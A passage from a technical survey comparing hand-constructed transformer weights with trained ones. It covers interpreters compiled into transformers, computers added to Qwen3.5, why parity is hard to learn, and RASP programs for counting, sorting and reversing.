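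Later constructions need less precision but pay for it elsewhere. Bates compares several of them for a machine that runs for t steps on an input of n symbols and uses s cells of tape. Three are shown here, without constant factors:

| Construction | Bits of precision | Width | Context window | Tokens per machine step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | log t | constant | n + t | 1 |
| Wei, Chen and Ma (2021) | constant | grows with log t | n + t | 1 |
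| Li and Wang (2025) | constant | constant | s | s |

Pérez and colleagues use one set of weights for runs of any length, but longer runs need higher numerical precision. Wei, Chen and Ma keep the precision fixed by writing positions in binary. Longer runs have longer position numbers, which need a wider network, so their result is a family of networks. Li and Wang keep both the network and the precision fixed, so only the context window has to grow, but the network may write up to s tokens to simulate one step.

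Bates turned the construction of Wei, Chen and Ma into software that sets all the weights from a rule table and a step limit. For the bracket checker with a limit of 100 steps, the vectors have 59 entries and a position takes seven bits. Seven attention layers find the last write to a cell by binary search, one bit per layer. The software multiplies attention scores by 9,999 to approximate hard attention. The stored values are zeros and ones, so 32-bit arithmetic handles them exactly.

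The same library has a recurrent network, based on work from the 1990s, that does rely on fine fractions. It stores a whole stack of symbols as one number between 0 and 1. In one version, removing a symbol multiplies the rounding error by 40, so even with 64-bit numbers only about nine removals are reliable. That is enough to check a string of eight brackets, although the proof behind the network covers strings of every length.

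### A computer in a loop

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* uses a design closer to an ordinary computer. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues feed the network's entire output back in as its next input. The input is a grid of columns with three parts: a scratchpad for the current calculation, a memory, and the program's instructions. A program counter in the scratchpad holds the position of the next instruction. Unlike a model that writes tokens, this network can overwrite its memory.

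The simplest version has a single instruction, SUBLEQ. It subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b, stores the result at b, and jumps to instruction c if the result is zero or less. Any computer program can be rewritten as a list of such instructions. To run each instruction, the network copies it into the scratchpad, copies in the two numbers, subtracts one from the other, writes the result to memory and updates the counter. A more general version replaces subtraction with other functions, such as matrix multiplication. None of the networks needs more than 13 layers, however long the program is.

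Copying requires attending to the right column. Each column's position is a binary number written with the digits +1 and −1, so 1,024 columns need ten-digit positions. The dot product of a ten-digit position with itself is 10, and with any other position it is at most 8, because each different digit lowers it by 2. Softmax therefore picks out the right column, and larger weights can make the error as small as desired. But more columns need longer positions, so this too is a family of networks, each with a fixed amount of memory, like a physical computer.

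*Loom*, a more recent design for looped transformers, compiles C programs for a network with eight layers and a grid of 155 by 1,024 numbers. The grid stores the program, so the same weights can run any program that fits. Each step takes the same amount of computation, no matter how long the program has been running.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives the network more memory by adding a blank column after every pass. Its weights must be multiples of a fixed number δ and can't exceed a fixed size, though the values computed along the way are still exact fractions. Musat proves how small the weights can be for a function f whose shortest program is K(f) bits long:

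smallest possible sum of |weight|^p, divided by δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If the only allowed weights are −1, 0 and 1, the left side is the number of non-zero weights. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long would then need roughly 50,000 of them. The lower bound holds because listing a network's non-zero weights turns it into a program. If there are N non-zero weights, each takes about log₂ N bits to locate, so a network with too few would give a program shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

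The theorem only concerns the smallest network that computes f, which gradient descent need not reach. It therefore doesn't imply that training finds short programs, even though weight decay, a standard part of training, also pushes weights towards zero.

### Percepta's interpreter

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta announced that it had built a computer inside a transformer. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and C++ programs can compile to. The network has seven layers, and its vectors have 36 entries. Each layer has 18 attention heads, so each head's keys and queries have two entries. The model code in the article implies 63,504 weights, not counting the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores.

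The program goes into the prompt as tokens, and the network then writes out an execution trace, with at most five tokens per instruction. To compute 3 + 5, it produces these results, each followed by a token that records changes such as the height of the stack, where the program keeps its working values:

| Instruction | Result | Change in height | Height afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
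| Push 5 | 5 | +1 | 2 |
| Add | 8 | −1 | 1 |

The trace only grows, so the network has to reconstruct the current state from earlier entries, as in the Turing machine simulation. To get the stack's height, a head attends equally to every recorded change in height. If the changes are +1, +1 and −1, their average is 1/3, and multiplying by the number of entries gives a height of 1. The instruction pointer, which gives the location of the next instruction, is also a running sum. Most instructions add 1 to it, and a jump adds or subtracts more.

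Memory needs a different kind of head, one that finds the value stored at a particular address. Each write to address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a read from address i uses the query (i, 1). The score is

(i, 1) · (2j, −j²) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The term i² is the same for every key, so the score is highest when j = i, and the next-best address scores 1 less. A public copy of the article prints the key as (2j, j²), without the minus sign. With that key, the lookup fails, because the highest address always wins. These are the scores for a read from address 3:

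| Address j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key (2j, −j²) | 0 | 5 | 8 | **9** | 8 | 5 |
| Key (2j, j²) | 0 | 7 | 16 | 27 | 40 | **55** |

Tzamos describes the j² term as a penalty, so the missing sign is probably a typo.

Keys with only one entry wouldn't work, because the score would be the query times the key, and only the largest or smallest key could ever have the highest score outright. In two dimensions, the keys lie on a parabola, where each is the farthest point in some direction, so a query in that direction gives it the highest score.

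The formula leaves two practical problems. If a program writes to the same address twice, both writes have the same key, and hard attention averages the old value with the new one. Tzamos doesn't explain how the interpreter avoids this. One solution would be to add t/T to the second entry of the key, where t is the time of the write and T is a limit on the length of the run. The latest write to an address would then score highest, and since the bonus is always less than 1, it could never lift a wrong address above the right one. The other problem is precision, because standard 32-bit numbers represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million (4,096²). Beyond address 4,096, neighbouring addresses can round to the same score.

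### Why two dimensions make it fast

Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so a trace of t tokens takes about t² comparisons. That is very slow for a program that runs for millions of steps.

A query with two entries is a direction in the plane, and the key with the highest score is the point farthest in that direction. This point is always a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around all the keys. The score rises to a single peak and then falls as you move along the corners, so a search can rule out a large share of the remaining corners with each comparison. Among a million keys, it needs about 20 comparisons. The software also has to update the hull as new keys arrive. The method extends to three dimensions, but quickly becomes less efficient beyond that.

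This shortcut relies on hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring key. Tzamos suggests approximating softmax with the k highest-scoring keys. The model code in the article uses PyTorch's standard softmax attention, so the speed comes from separate decoding software that replaces this attention step.

Percepta reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. A compiled Sudoku solver running inside the network solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes, enough time for about five million tokens at that rate. If the solver and the interpreter are both correct, the answer is correct too, and the network doesn't need to have learned anything about Sudoku.

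### Were any of the weights trained?

The evidence suggests that Percepta compiled the interpreter into the model's weights and trained none of it. Tzamos writes that the model "learns" an interpreter, but the next sentence mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". The article describes no training data or training run, and the summary in Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) mentions only building. On GitHub, Percepta describes its `transformer-vm` software as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights. *Loom*'s comparison of the two systems, however, lists Percepta's weights as "constructed or trained, unspecified". Tzamos adds that networks with two-entry heads can be trained efficiently, but gives no figures and leaves large trained models of this kind for future work.

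An independent rebuild supports the basic design. An AI coding agent built it from the article, without Percepta's code or weights, and described the work in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, published by @austegard.com. The agent used the key with the minus sign and compiled a 12-instruction interpreter into 964 parameters, with only five of the 18 heads active. On every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, the trace matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token. In a test with 50,000 stored entries, the fast lookup was 35 times faster than checking every key. The rebuild doesn't confirm Percepta's speed or its much larger instruction set.

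### Processors inside a language model

Percepta's network runs programs but can't hold a conversation. Later in 2026, developers began adding compiled computers to Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight language models from Alibaba. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes two of these projects. Qwenputer implements a 32-bit RISC-V processor, a standard design for real chips, in layers added to the 4-billion-parameter model. QwenPU adds a vector unit to this processor, which lets it work on several numbers at once.

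QwenPU can run a tiny story-writing language model, stories260K, as a C program. This is extremely slow because the large model must process about 53,000 tokens for each token of the story, or about 25,000 per character.

LM² avoids the processor. Chawla and Dhiman trained a small story generator and compiled it directly into 40 new layers, which they placed before the 24 layers of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The large model then needs only one token per character.

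The main difficulty was arithmetic. Qwen's number format, bfloat16, represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, but not every larger one. An ordinary trained network would produce sums outside this range and pick up rounding errors. The researchers therefore trained the generator with small whole-number weights and hidden units that are either on or off. A unit turns on when its input z reaches a threshold θ, which two ReLU units can compute exactly for whole numbers:

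on or off = ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

If z is at least θ, the difference is 1, and otherwise both terms are 0. As long as z has a range of at most 511, the computation can stay within the numbers that are represented exactly. The added layers hold the generator's memory of earlier text. Some of these layers are recurrent and keep a state that the network can overwrite.

In tests of 300 characters, the compiled generator produced the same text as a separate whole-number version. The researchers padded Qwen's matrices with zeros and rescaled its normalisation weights, which preserves its computation except for rounding. On 16 prompts, 15 of the modified model's continuations were identical to the original model's. In a version built on the 4-billion-parameter model, 11 of 16 were identical.

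This exactness has drawbacks. The combined 0.8B model takes up 18.1 GB, although 0.8 billion parameters in bfloat16 need only about 1.6 GB. The generator also predicts stories less well than stories260K (1.145 bits per character against 0.894, where lower is better), and its stories become inconsistent about their characters within a few sentences. The researchers suspect that its 16-character window and restricted arithmetic are partly responsible, but they didn't test the two separately.

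An outside program prompts Qwen to classify whether a message requests a story, and switches to the generator if Qwen answers yes. Qwen classified 56 of 60 test messages correctly. Its own layers don't use the generator when they answer a question. LM² is unusual among constructions because its algorithm came from gradient descent, and the compiler only copied it. The compiler could make an exact copy because the researchers had restricted training to networks it could handle.

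### From "Turing complete" to language models

Pérez and colleagues proved that for every Turing machine, some setting of a transformer's weights simulates it. This does not imply, as people sometimes assume, that language models can carry out any computation. A trained model has one particular setting of the weights, and the same Turing-complete class also contains networks that output the same token forever.

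A hand-constructed transformer can simulate a universal Turing machine, which takes a description of any other machine as input, so a single set of weights could in principle run any program. But this doesn't show that GPT or Qwen has such weights.

Turing completeness is also a poor guide to what an architecture learns. Pérez and colleagues proved that both the transformer and the Neural GPU, an older design based on convolutions, are Turing complete. Yet other researchers had trained Neural GPUs to multiply decimal numbers, while standard transformers did poorly on inputs longer than those in training. Turing completeness can't explain that difference.

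Real models also have limited memory. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of W tokens, a full window can hold at most V^W different sequences. A model that always picks its highest-scoring token must eventually repeat one of them and then loop forever. Laptops have finite memory too and still run programs, so this objection isn't decisive. In practice, how many steps a model can carry out correctly matters more, and Turing completeness doesn't determine that number.

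Constructions are more useful for refuting claims that transformers can't do something. Percepta's network writes one token at a time, but the Sudoku solver it runs can still try a number, record that it failed and try another. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't rule out solving Sudoku, although some people have argued that models fail at it because they can't take back an early mistake. The construction doesn't explain why trained models have done poorly at Sudoku.

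### Training a transformer to execute programs

The agent behind the @austegard.com rebuild also tried to train an interpreter. Percepta hadn't claimed this would work, and the agent later called the attempt a wrong turn, but it allows a direct comparison between construction and training on the same kind of task. The trained networks had to produce execution traces for small programs. At first, none of the 50 test traces was perfect. Training with a curriculum, which introduces harder examples gradually, raised that to 39.

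The remaining errors came from addition. When the agent split each instruction into smaller operations, it found that the network retrieved both numbers from the stack perfectly and then failed to add them. Attention had learned the lookup that the construction needs its parabola for, but the MLP layers had not reliably learned addition, which is easy to set by hand. The agent suggested that this happened because addition made up too small a part of the training task.

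The agent concluded that gradient descent was the bottleneck, not the architecture. The compiled interpreter does rule out the architecture as the bottleneck, but the experiment tested only a few training methods on one small project, so other methods might succeed. The account also doesn't show whether the trained heads used anything like the parabolic keys.

Bates also proposes starting gradient descent from compiled weights instead of random ones. This experiment could show how much the weights can change before the simulation breaks, and whether training on a narrow set of inputs replaces the general algorithm with shortcuts.

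## Parity: simple to construct, hard to learn

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The string 1,0,1 has two, so its parity is even. A machine with two states can solve the task by switching state at every 1. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, point out that recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, learn parity easily and stay correct on strings longer than those in training. Transformers have persistent trouble learning it, even though theorists have constructed several sets of transformer weights that solve it.

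Flipping any one bit of a string changes its parity, but a head that averages over n positions gives each bit only about 1/n of the weight, so the network has to detect a very small difference. Parity also lies outside AC⁰, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute it at every length if its heads each pick a single position, or if they use softmax with a fixed number of bits of precision. A construction therefore needs either heads that average over many positions, with precision that grows with the length of the string, or more layers for longer strings.

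### Counting the 1s and checking a position

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives explicit weights for a softmax transformer that computes parity for inputs of any length. The transformer has two layers and uses vectors with nine entries. It counts the 1s, finds the position whose number equals the count, and checks whether that position is odd or even.

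An extra token at position 0 collects the answer. The string 1,0,1 then has n = 4 tokens, of which k = 2 are 1s, and the network works as follows:

1. Each position i starts with its token as a one-hot vector, the number i/n, and a sign that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.
2. A head in the first layer attends equally to every position. It averages the entries that mark a 1, which gives k/n = 2/4, and the entries that mark the extra token, which gives 1/n = 1/4.
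3. The first MLP layer computes [ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1)]/n at each position. This is 1/n where i = k and 0 elsewhere, so only position 2 gets a mark, of size 1/4.
4. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Both average the marks, and the network subtracts the second average from the first. Position 2 is even, so the result is negative, which means "even".

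When n is even, the final score is

s = (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c) / n²

where c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. With c = 1, the score for 1,0,1 is about −0.095, which the output layer turns into a 47.6% probability of "odd". That is correct, but only just. With 1,000 tokens, the probability differs from one half by less than a millionth. Chiang and Cholak's implementation still got every answer right on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and they showed that layer normalization without its stabilising constant can make the network as confident as desired.

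They then tried to train a transformer with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings. It never learned parity, and neither did the many other versions they tried. To see why, they took the constructed network and varied the single weight that produces k/n. At its correct value of 1 the network is perfect, but on either side the error swings up and down rapidly because the weight scales the count of ones. If the weight is 1.01 and the string has 100 ones, the network computes a count of 101 and checks the neighbouring position, which gives the wrong answer. This makes the solution hard for gradient descent to find, since it works best when the error falls steadily as the weights approach a solution.

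Other constructions avoid some of the unusual ingredients:

| Construction | Layers | Attention | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Softmax | A positional encoding, i/n, that depends on the string's length |
| *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) | 3 | Softmax | Every token seeing the whole string, and positional encodings with no stated limit on their size |
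| Yang and colleagues (2025) | 2 | Hard | Layer normalization without its stabilising constant |
| Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* | 4 | Softmax | Positional encodings that grow like a power of the position |

Like Chiang and Cholak's construction, the four-layer construction concentrates attention on the position whose number equals the count. It works with or without a causal mask and needs no layer normalization, but its positional encoding includes i¹⁰, which is already 10³⁰ at position 1,000.

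Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. The output of a single attention layer is a set of fractions whose numerators and denominators are linear in the input bits. The rest of the computation is equivalent to checking the signs of a fixed number of low-degree polynomials. In a random string of n bits, flipping a single bit can alter those signs for only about √n of the bits, up to logarithmic factors, whereas flipping any bit changes the parity.

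### Two programs in ALTA

Shaw and colleagues used their compiler, ALTA, to compile parity in two different ways. Unlike Tracr, ALTA gives every layer the same weights, so the network repeats one step until a chosen variable indicates that it has finished.

Second, ALTA describes an MLP layer as a list of transition rules, whereas Tracr uses a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values. Each rule has conditions and one update, and a variable keeps its value if no rule applies to it. Each rule needs one hidden unit. For a rule with N conditions, the first matrix has a 1 for each required value and the bias is 1 − N, so the unit reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold. The second matrix subtracts the old value and adds the new one. One ALTA program parses commands such as "jump twice". Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP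 needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

The sequential program for parity passes a running answer from left to right. Each position stores `parity`, which starts as its own bit, and `done`, which starts as true only at the first position. Two heads copy these values from the left neighbour, and the MLP layer then does the following:

```
if not done and done_left:
    parity = parity_left XOR parity
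    done   = 1
```

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. On the string 1,0,1, the values of `parity` are:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (done) | 0 | 1 |
| After one layer | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 1 |
| After two layers | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 0 (done) |

The last position holds 0, so the string has even parity. A string of N bits takes N − 1 passes through the layer. The program compiles to seven rules. Two change `parity`, one sets `done`, and four clear the copied values before the next pass. No rule covers a left neighbour with parity 0, because nothing changes in that case.

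One version of this program uses absolute positions, and a head finds the left neighbour by its position number. The other uses relative positions, so the head attends one place to the left, and a start token marks where to begin. The relative version has no position numbers, so the same weights work at any length if the loop runs long enough.

The other program, Sum + Modulo, needs only one layer. It counts the 1s using a start token, as Tracr's sorting program does to count smaller tokens. On 1,0,1 the head outputs 1/3, which the MLP layer converts to a count of 2, and the remainder after dividing by 2 is 0. But an MLP layer can't compute remainders in general, so it needs a separate rule for each possible count.

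### What training found

Shaw and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. In ordinary training, the network saw only inputs and answers. They tried eight versions of the network, with 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and relative or absolute positions.

They also trained networks on execution traces. They ran a program on every training string, recorded all its variables before and after each MLP layer, and trained an MLP to reproduce the changes. The attention weights came from the compiler. This gives the network much more help than ordinary training does, because someone has already chosen the algorithm and the way its variables are stored. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%:

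| Training | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces: sequential, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traces: sequential, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Traces: Sum + Modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Ordinary: relative positions (four networks) | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| Ordinary: absolute positions (four networks) | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |

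Every network except Chiang and Cholak's much smaller ones learned parity at the lengths it trained on. "Hard to learn" therefore mostly means that training doesn't find a rule that works for longer strings.

With relative positions, the ordinary networks could handle some longer strings, but only if the number of 1s was within the range they had trained on. Slightly above 20 ones, they gave the same answer to every string. Sum + Modulo would do the same if its rules stopped at 20, and Shaw and colleagues conclude that the trained networks resemble it more than the sequential program. The match isn't exact, since the best ordinary network reached 65% on longer strings, against 78% for the one trained on Sum + Modulo traces. The researchers also compared only behaviour and didn't look for a count inside the networks, so the mechanism could be different.

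The 8-layer networks couldn't have run the sequential program on a 20-bit string, because it needs 19 passes. The 40-layer networks with shared weights and relative positions could have, and the program would have worked on the longer test strings too, but training didn't find it. Training also didn't favour the program with fewer rules, since the sequential program has 7 and Sum + Modulo needs 31 to cover the training set. This is evidence against using the number of rules to measure how simple a program is for a transformer, though other measures, such as the length of a RASP program, might work better. Sum + Modulo does need fewer layers. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, cite the result in support of their hypothesis that training is best at finding shallow, parallel algorithms.

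### Which weights the data determine

The trace results vary so much because the training strings test some programs more thoroughly than others. Shaw and colleagues call a set of rules minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change the output for at least one training example.

Sum + Modulo isn't minimal for strings of up to 20 bits. Its rule for 21 ones never applies, so the corresponding hidden unit is always 0, and the weights that lead out of it can take any value without affecting any training prediction. The same is true of a weight that represents an unnecessary condition. The loss in the proof also penalises large weights, and only this penalty acts on these weights, pulling them towards zero and erasing the rule. The compiled weights are therefore not a strict local optimum, because at least one weight can change without increasing the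 loss.

They also proved a converse. If the rules are minimal and the penalty is small enough, changing any one compiled weight slightly in either direction increases the loss. Both proofs cover only the MLP weights and assume training on traces. The converse doesn't rule out lowering the loss by changing several weights together, and it doesn't show that gradient descent would reach the compiled weights from a random start.

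Even so, the idea predicted the trace results well. The researchers deleted the parts of each program that the training strings never used. Sum + Modulo lost its rules for higher counts, and the sequential program with absolute positions lost its encodings for later positions. The sequential program with relative positions lost nothing it needed; the string 1,0,1 alone triggers all seven of its rules. This was also the only program for which training on traces produced a network that worked on all the longer strings.

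The training data were enough to determine this program's rules, but only once the network was already using the program's variables. Minimality doesn't explain why ordinary training didn't find the program.

### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin attribute the difficulty to the shape of the loss around a solution. They start from average sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that alter a function's output, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for parity, about √n for majority (whether most bits are 1), and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

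To keep a single bit's influence from shrinking like 1/n, a transformer needs larger weights or layer normalization that magnifies small differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that for parity with fixed weights, the average squared magnification must grow roughly like √n. The network then depends on dividing by a very small number, and a slight change in the weights can change that number a lot.

Their main theorem makes this precise. Take a transformer T with L layers, vectors with d entries (where d > 12L), and outputs of ±1. Add a random change Δ of size ρ to its weights, leaving the positional encodings alone. For very long inputs, and then for ever smaller ρ, the average squared change in the output satisfies

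average of (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))² ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − L·e^(−Ω(d))

The last term is negligible in a wide network, so for parity the right-hand side is close to 1, which is as bad as replacing every answer with 0. For majority and the first bit, it is no more than 0 in the limit, so the theorem predicts no problem. The theorem extends what Chiang and Cholak saw in one weight of one construction to every solution it covers. It also explains the failures on longer strings, because weights that are even slightly off a perfect solution fail once the input is long enough.

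The theorem applies to transformers with layer normalization, bounded positional encodings and no causal mask. It does not cover the four-layer construction of Kozachinskiy and colleagues, which has no layer normalization and uses unbounded positional encodings. The theorem also describes only the shape of the loss in the limit of infinite input length, not the path that training takes through it.

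Experiments support this at realistic lengths. Hahn and Rofin trained each transformer on inputs of one fixed length, from 4 to 30, and kept the runs that succeeded. For parity, sharpness (how much small random changes to the weights alter the output) rose steadily with length. For the three less sensitive functions they tried, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. Gradient descent can therefore find these sharp solutions at short lengths.

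### When the gradient hardly depends on the answer

A separate argument concerns a harder problem, in which only some of the bits count and the network has to discover which. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a subset S is the product of its bits, χ_S(x). For a network f trained on squared error, the gradient is proportional to

average of f(x)∇f(x) − average of χ_S(x)∇f(x)

Only the second term depends on S. Over all possible inputs, the parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of ∇f with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most the average of |∇f|². For a typical subset, the informative part of the gradient is therefore at most about 2^(−n/2) times the size of ∇f, a factor of around 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 bits. An estimate from m examples has noise of about 1/√m, so detecting the signal would take something like 2ⁿ examples.

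*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) uses this argument for parity over a subset chosen uniformly at random. The argument applies to any architecture, including networks that can easily express the answer. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the same kind of argument to majority over a hidden subset.

The argument requires the gradient to be noisy or averaged over many examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from carefully prepared starting weights, which don't depend on the subset. These starting weights are a kind of construction, quite unlike the random weights people normally use.

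The argument also doesn't directly apply to the parity of a whole string, where there is no hidden subset to find. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure called globality that separates the two problems. Globality is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give useful information about the answer. The counts include the number of 1s, which determines the parity of the whole string but gives very little information about the parity of a large hidden subset. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if globality stays constant as inputs grow. By this measure, whole-string parity at a fixed length should be learnable, as it was for Shaw and colleagues, whose networks behaved as if they were counting.

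Hahn and Rofin's account and the gradient argument therefore explain different failures. The parity of three hidden bits out of 100 has a sensitivity of only 3, and there are few enough subsets of three that the gradient still has a usable signal. Transformers learn such parities well. With 50 hidden bits out of 100, both obstacles are present.

### Writing down the running parity

A scratchpad removes much of the difficulty. For the input 1,0,1, the model writes 1, 1, 0, where each new token is the XOR of the next bit and the previous token. This is ALTA's sequential program with written tokens in place of repeated layers. Each step depends on only two bits, so its sensitivity stays constant, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem no longer implies that the solution must be sharp. They trained a transformer this way, and sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

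The scratchpad also changes the training data, because the model sees the correct running parity at every step, much like the networks that Shaw and colleagues trained on traces. Extra tokens alone may not be enough for a model to learn parity. Abbe and colleagues proved that for a related task about cycles in graphs, a scratchpad leaves the problem just as hard if the training data don't specify its contents.

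Several papers prove that training succeeds when the steps are supplied:

- *Hidden subsets.* Kim and Suzuki, in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), proved that transformers can learn the parity of a hidden subset efficiently with intermediate steps.
- *Whole strings.* *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer to solve whole-string parity if it sees the correct earlier steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for whole-string parity with intermediate steps, and a much weaker one without them.

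The sequential program works on strings of any length, but trained models still have trouble with strings longer than those they were trained on. Abbe and colleagues designed a scratchpad in which the model computes each new state from the previous one. After training on parities of up to 30 bits, their model worked on 50 to 55 bits. Earlier work had extended only about 10 bits beyond the training length.

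Training can also move the written steps into the network. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a procedure that trains one layer at a time to compute parity as a tree, first combining pairs of bits, then pairs of those results. After each stage, the newly trained layer's attention splits almost evenly between the two correct inputs at every node, and later stages leave it unchanged. The finished network computes the answer without writing out intermediate steps. The proof covers the mechanism as well as the answers, showing that the trained weights implement the same tree a person would build by hand. Unlike ordinary training, however, the procedure follows the tree level by level and rounds the weights to whole numbers after each update.

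## Counting, sorting and reversing: where constructions and training often agree

Training rarely finds a parity rule that works on longer strings, but it is better at producing the count. Weiss and colleagues wrote short RASP programs for counting, sorting and reversing, then compared them with ordinary transformers trained on the same tasks.

### Three programs

A histogram gives the number of times each token occurs in the input:

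```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

`selector_width` counts the positions that a selector picks, using the same start-token method as Tracr's sorting program. Take the input "aaba" with a start token in front. At each "a", the head attends equally to the start token and the three a's, so the start token gets a weight of 1/4, which the MLP layer converts to 3. At "b", the head attends equally to the start token and the one b, so the start token gets 1/2, which the MLP layer converts to 1. The output is [3, 3, 1, 3]. Without a start token, the program needs a second head.

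The sorting program counts and then moves tokens, like Tracr's `sort_unique`, but it also accepts repeated tokens:

```
before = select(tokens, tokens, <) or
         (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
target = selector_width(before)
sorted = aggregate(select(target, indices, ==), tokens)
```

The second line keeps repeated tokens in their original order. On "dbcb", the program works as follows:

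| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | b | c | b |
| Tokens that belong before it | b, c, b | none | b, b | b |
| Target position | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Output | b | b | c | d |

To reverse a string, a network first needs its length:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select_all, indices == 0)
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

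On "abcd", the first head averages [1, 0, 0, 0] over all positions and gets 1/4, so the length is 4. In the second head, position 0 attends to position 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 and copies "d", position 1 copies "c", and so on, which gives "dcba". The second head depends on the first head's result, so the program takes two layers.

### Trained networks beside the programs

For each task, Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers of the size the program requires, on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens. They also trained smaller ones to see whether that size was necessary.

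| Task | Program's size | Best accuracy at that size | Average accuracy when smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, start token | 1 layer, 1 head | 100% | not possible |
| Histogram, no start token | 1 layer, 2 heads | 99.97% | 91.9% (one head) |
| Reversing | 2 layers, 1 head each | 99.99% | 23.1% (one layer) |
| Sorting | 2 layers, 1 head each | 99.96% | 99.0% (one layer) |

For the histogram with a start token, the trained head's attention pattern matched the program's. For reversing, only the second head behaved exactly like `flip`. The first favoured the last position instead of attending evenly to all of them. The last position's index also reveals the sequence length, so the first head may just be finding the length another way. The researchers compared these patterns by eye and didn't intervene on the heads to confirm what they do.

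A one-layer network can't run the RASP program for sorting, because the program has to finish counting before it can move any tokens. One-layer networks still learned to sort well, with attention that was close to uniform. Weiss and colleagues concluded that they had learned a bucket sort. In this method, one head finds how often each of the 100 possible tokens occurs, and each position uses these counts to work out which token belongs there. For example, if the input has two b's, one c and one d, position 2 (counting from zero) must hold "c". Bucket sort needs a fixed, fairly small vocabulary, whereas the RASP program can sort any tokens that have an order. When the loss also rewarded the program's attention patterns, a two-layer network learned those patterns and sorted with 99.0% accuracy.

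Later work found other arrangements in trained sorting networks. In some of the networks in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), two heads split the vocabulary, each covering its own range. In others, one head does the copying while the second attends to the same tokens and slightly corrects it. Gradually shrinking one head's range turns the first arrangement into the second, but no equally smooth change reverses this. In the RASP program, by contrast, one head counts and another moves tokens.

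### Two ways to count

Trained networks also count in more than one way. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied one-layer networks that compute histograms of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32. They constructed weights for two mechanisms, then looked for those mechanisms in trained networks.

In inventory-based counting, attention only averages the input, and the MLP layer has a hidden unit for every token in the alphabet. Each token's vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. For "aaba", the average is 3/4 of the vector for "a" plus 1/4 of the vector for "b". The residual stream adds the position's own token, and every hidden unit subtracts 1. At a position that holds "a", this gives

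unit for "a": ReLU(3/4 + 1 − 1) = 3/4

unit for "b": ReLU(1/4 + 0 − 1) = 0

Only the unit for the position's own token is active, and multiplying its value by the length of 4 gives a count of 3.

In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens, and a single hidden unit is enough. The start token's vector is the sum of all the other tokens' vectors, so it matches every query as well as an identical token does. If a token occurs k times among n, the weight on the start token is

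a = e / ((k + 1)e + n − k)

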